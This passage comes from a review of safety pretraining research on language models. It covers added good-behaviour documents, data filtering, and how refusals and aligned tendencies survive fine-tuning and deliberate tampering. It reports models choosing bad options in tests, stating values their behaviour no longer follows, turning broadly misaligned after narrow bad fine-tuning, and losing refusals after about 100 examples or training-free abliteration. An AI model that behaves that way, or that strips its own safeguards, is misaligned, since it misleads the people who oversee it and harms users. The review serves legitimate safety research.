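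After both models had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of the good examples over post-training, because the post-training data was mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests and wasn't designed to prevent deception. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through hours of work as an agent. The added documents lowered the models' scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

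The documents also worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. In a separate comparison after post-training, models chose the bad option 13.2% of the time if they had seen the documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had seen them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. This is encouraging for retrofitting, because a developer could train an existing pretrained model on those extra tokens and then repeat only the post-training. A full pretraining run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a billion tokens would take about 36 chip-hours, plus the work of producing the documents.

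Results for larger models are more mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to about 100 billion weights, using between 10 million and 1 billion tokens of such documents late in training. The documents helped when combined with suitable post-training, but worked less well when they only described a behaviour and neither they nor the fine-tuning data contained direct examples of it. A model could also still state the motives it had been taught when its behaviour no longer followed them, so asking a model about its values is a poor test of this kind of training.

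### Harmless fine-tuning and deliberate tampering

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the good behaviour survived harmless fine-tuning. After more than 700 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, each model chose the bad option about as often as before. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations made all the models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The model trained on the good examples was no more resistant than the others.

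Tests of deliberate tampering on SafeLM have had conflicting results. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found, in a small test with 100 prompts, that versions of SafeLM trained with several of the ingredients together kept most of their refusals, while simpler versions lost many.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found less encouraging results. It covered a wider range of easy tampering methods that require no training, and compared SafeLM with an ordinary Qwen model and a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence, designed to ruin the model's abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Harmful answers rose substantially despite the safeguards. The self-destructive defence probably had little chance to help, since nobody was fine-tuning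 the model. The three models differ in size and origin, so the results don't show which approach is best, but they do show that safety pretraining fits the pattern Hossain and colleagues found in refusals generally.

Safety pretraining therefore looks most useful to a company that might accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it. It offers much less protection against someone who deliberately tries to remove the refusals.

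### Why knowledge is harder to restore than a bad habit

Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that filtering a whole scientific or engineering field out of the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, but that filtering doesn't do so for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal.

They base this partly on the study by Maini and colleagues, in which filtering alone made the model less safe. The later *Beyond Safe Data* also supports them, since filtering failed in its invented world of drugs. The main exception is *Alignment Pretraining*, where removing text about AI made the models choose the bad option less often, though adding good examples helped far more. Filtering can evidently change a tendency, but that doesn't mean the change will last.

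A plausible reason is that a model can learn a tendency from a few examples but needs many to learn a body of knowledge. If a field consists of 5,000 independent facts, an attacker who trains a model on 100 of them restores only 2% of the field. Complying with harmful requests is closer to a single tendency, so a model that learns to comply from 100 examples is likely to comply with the next request too, even on another subject. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed only 100 examples to remove Llama 2's refusals, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after training on more than 24,000 papers.

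The experiment with bad advice fits this explanation, since training on one narrow subject changed behaviour on many others. The success of documents added at the very end of pretraining fits it too. If a developer can instil a good tendency with so little training, someone with the weights can probably instil a bad one with just as little.

The explanation also accounts for an exception that Casper and colleagues note. Filtering has not produced lasting safeguards for some niche scientific topics, even though these are knowledge rather than tendencies. A niche topic may contain so little that a few documents can restore it. How long a gap in a model's training lasts may therefore depend mostly on how much someone would have to teach the model to fill it.
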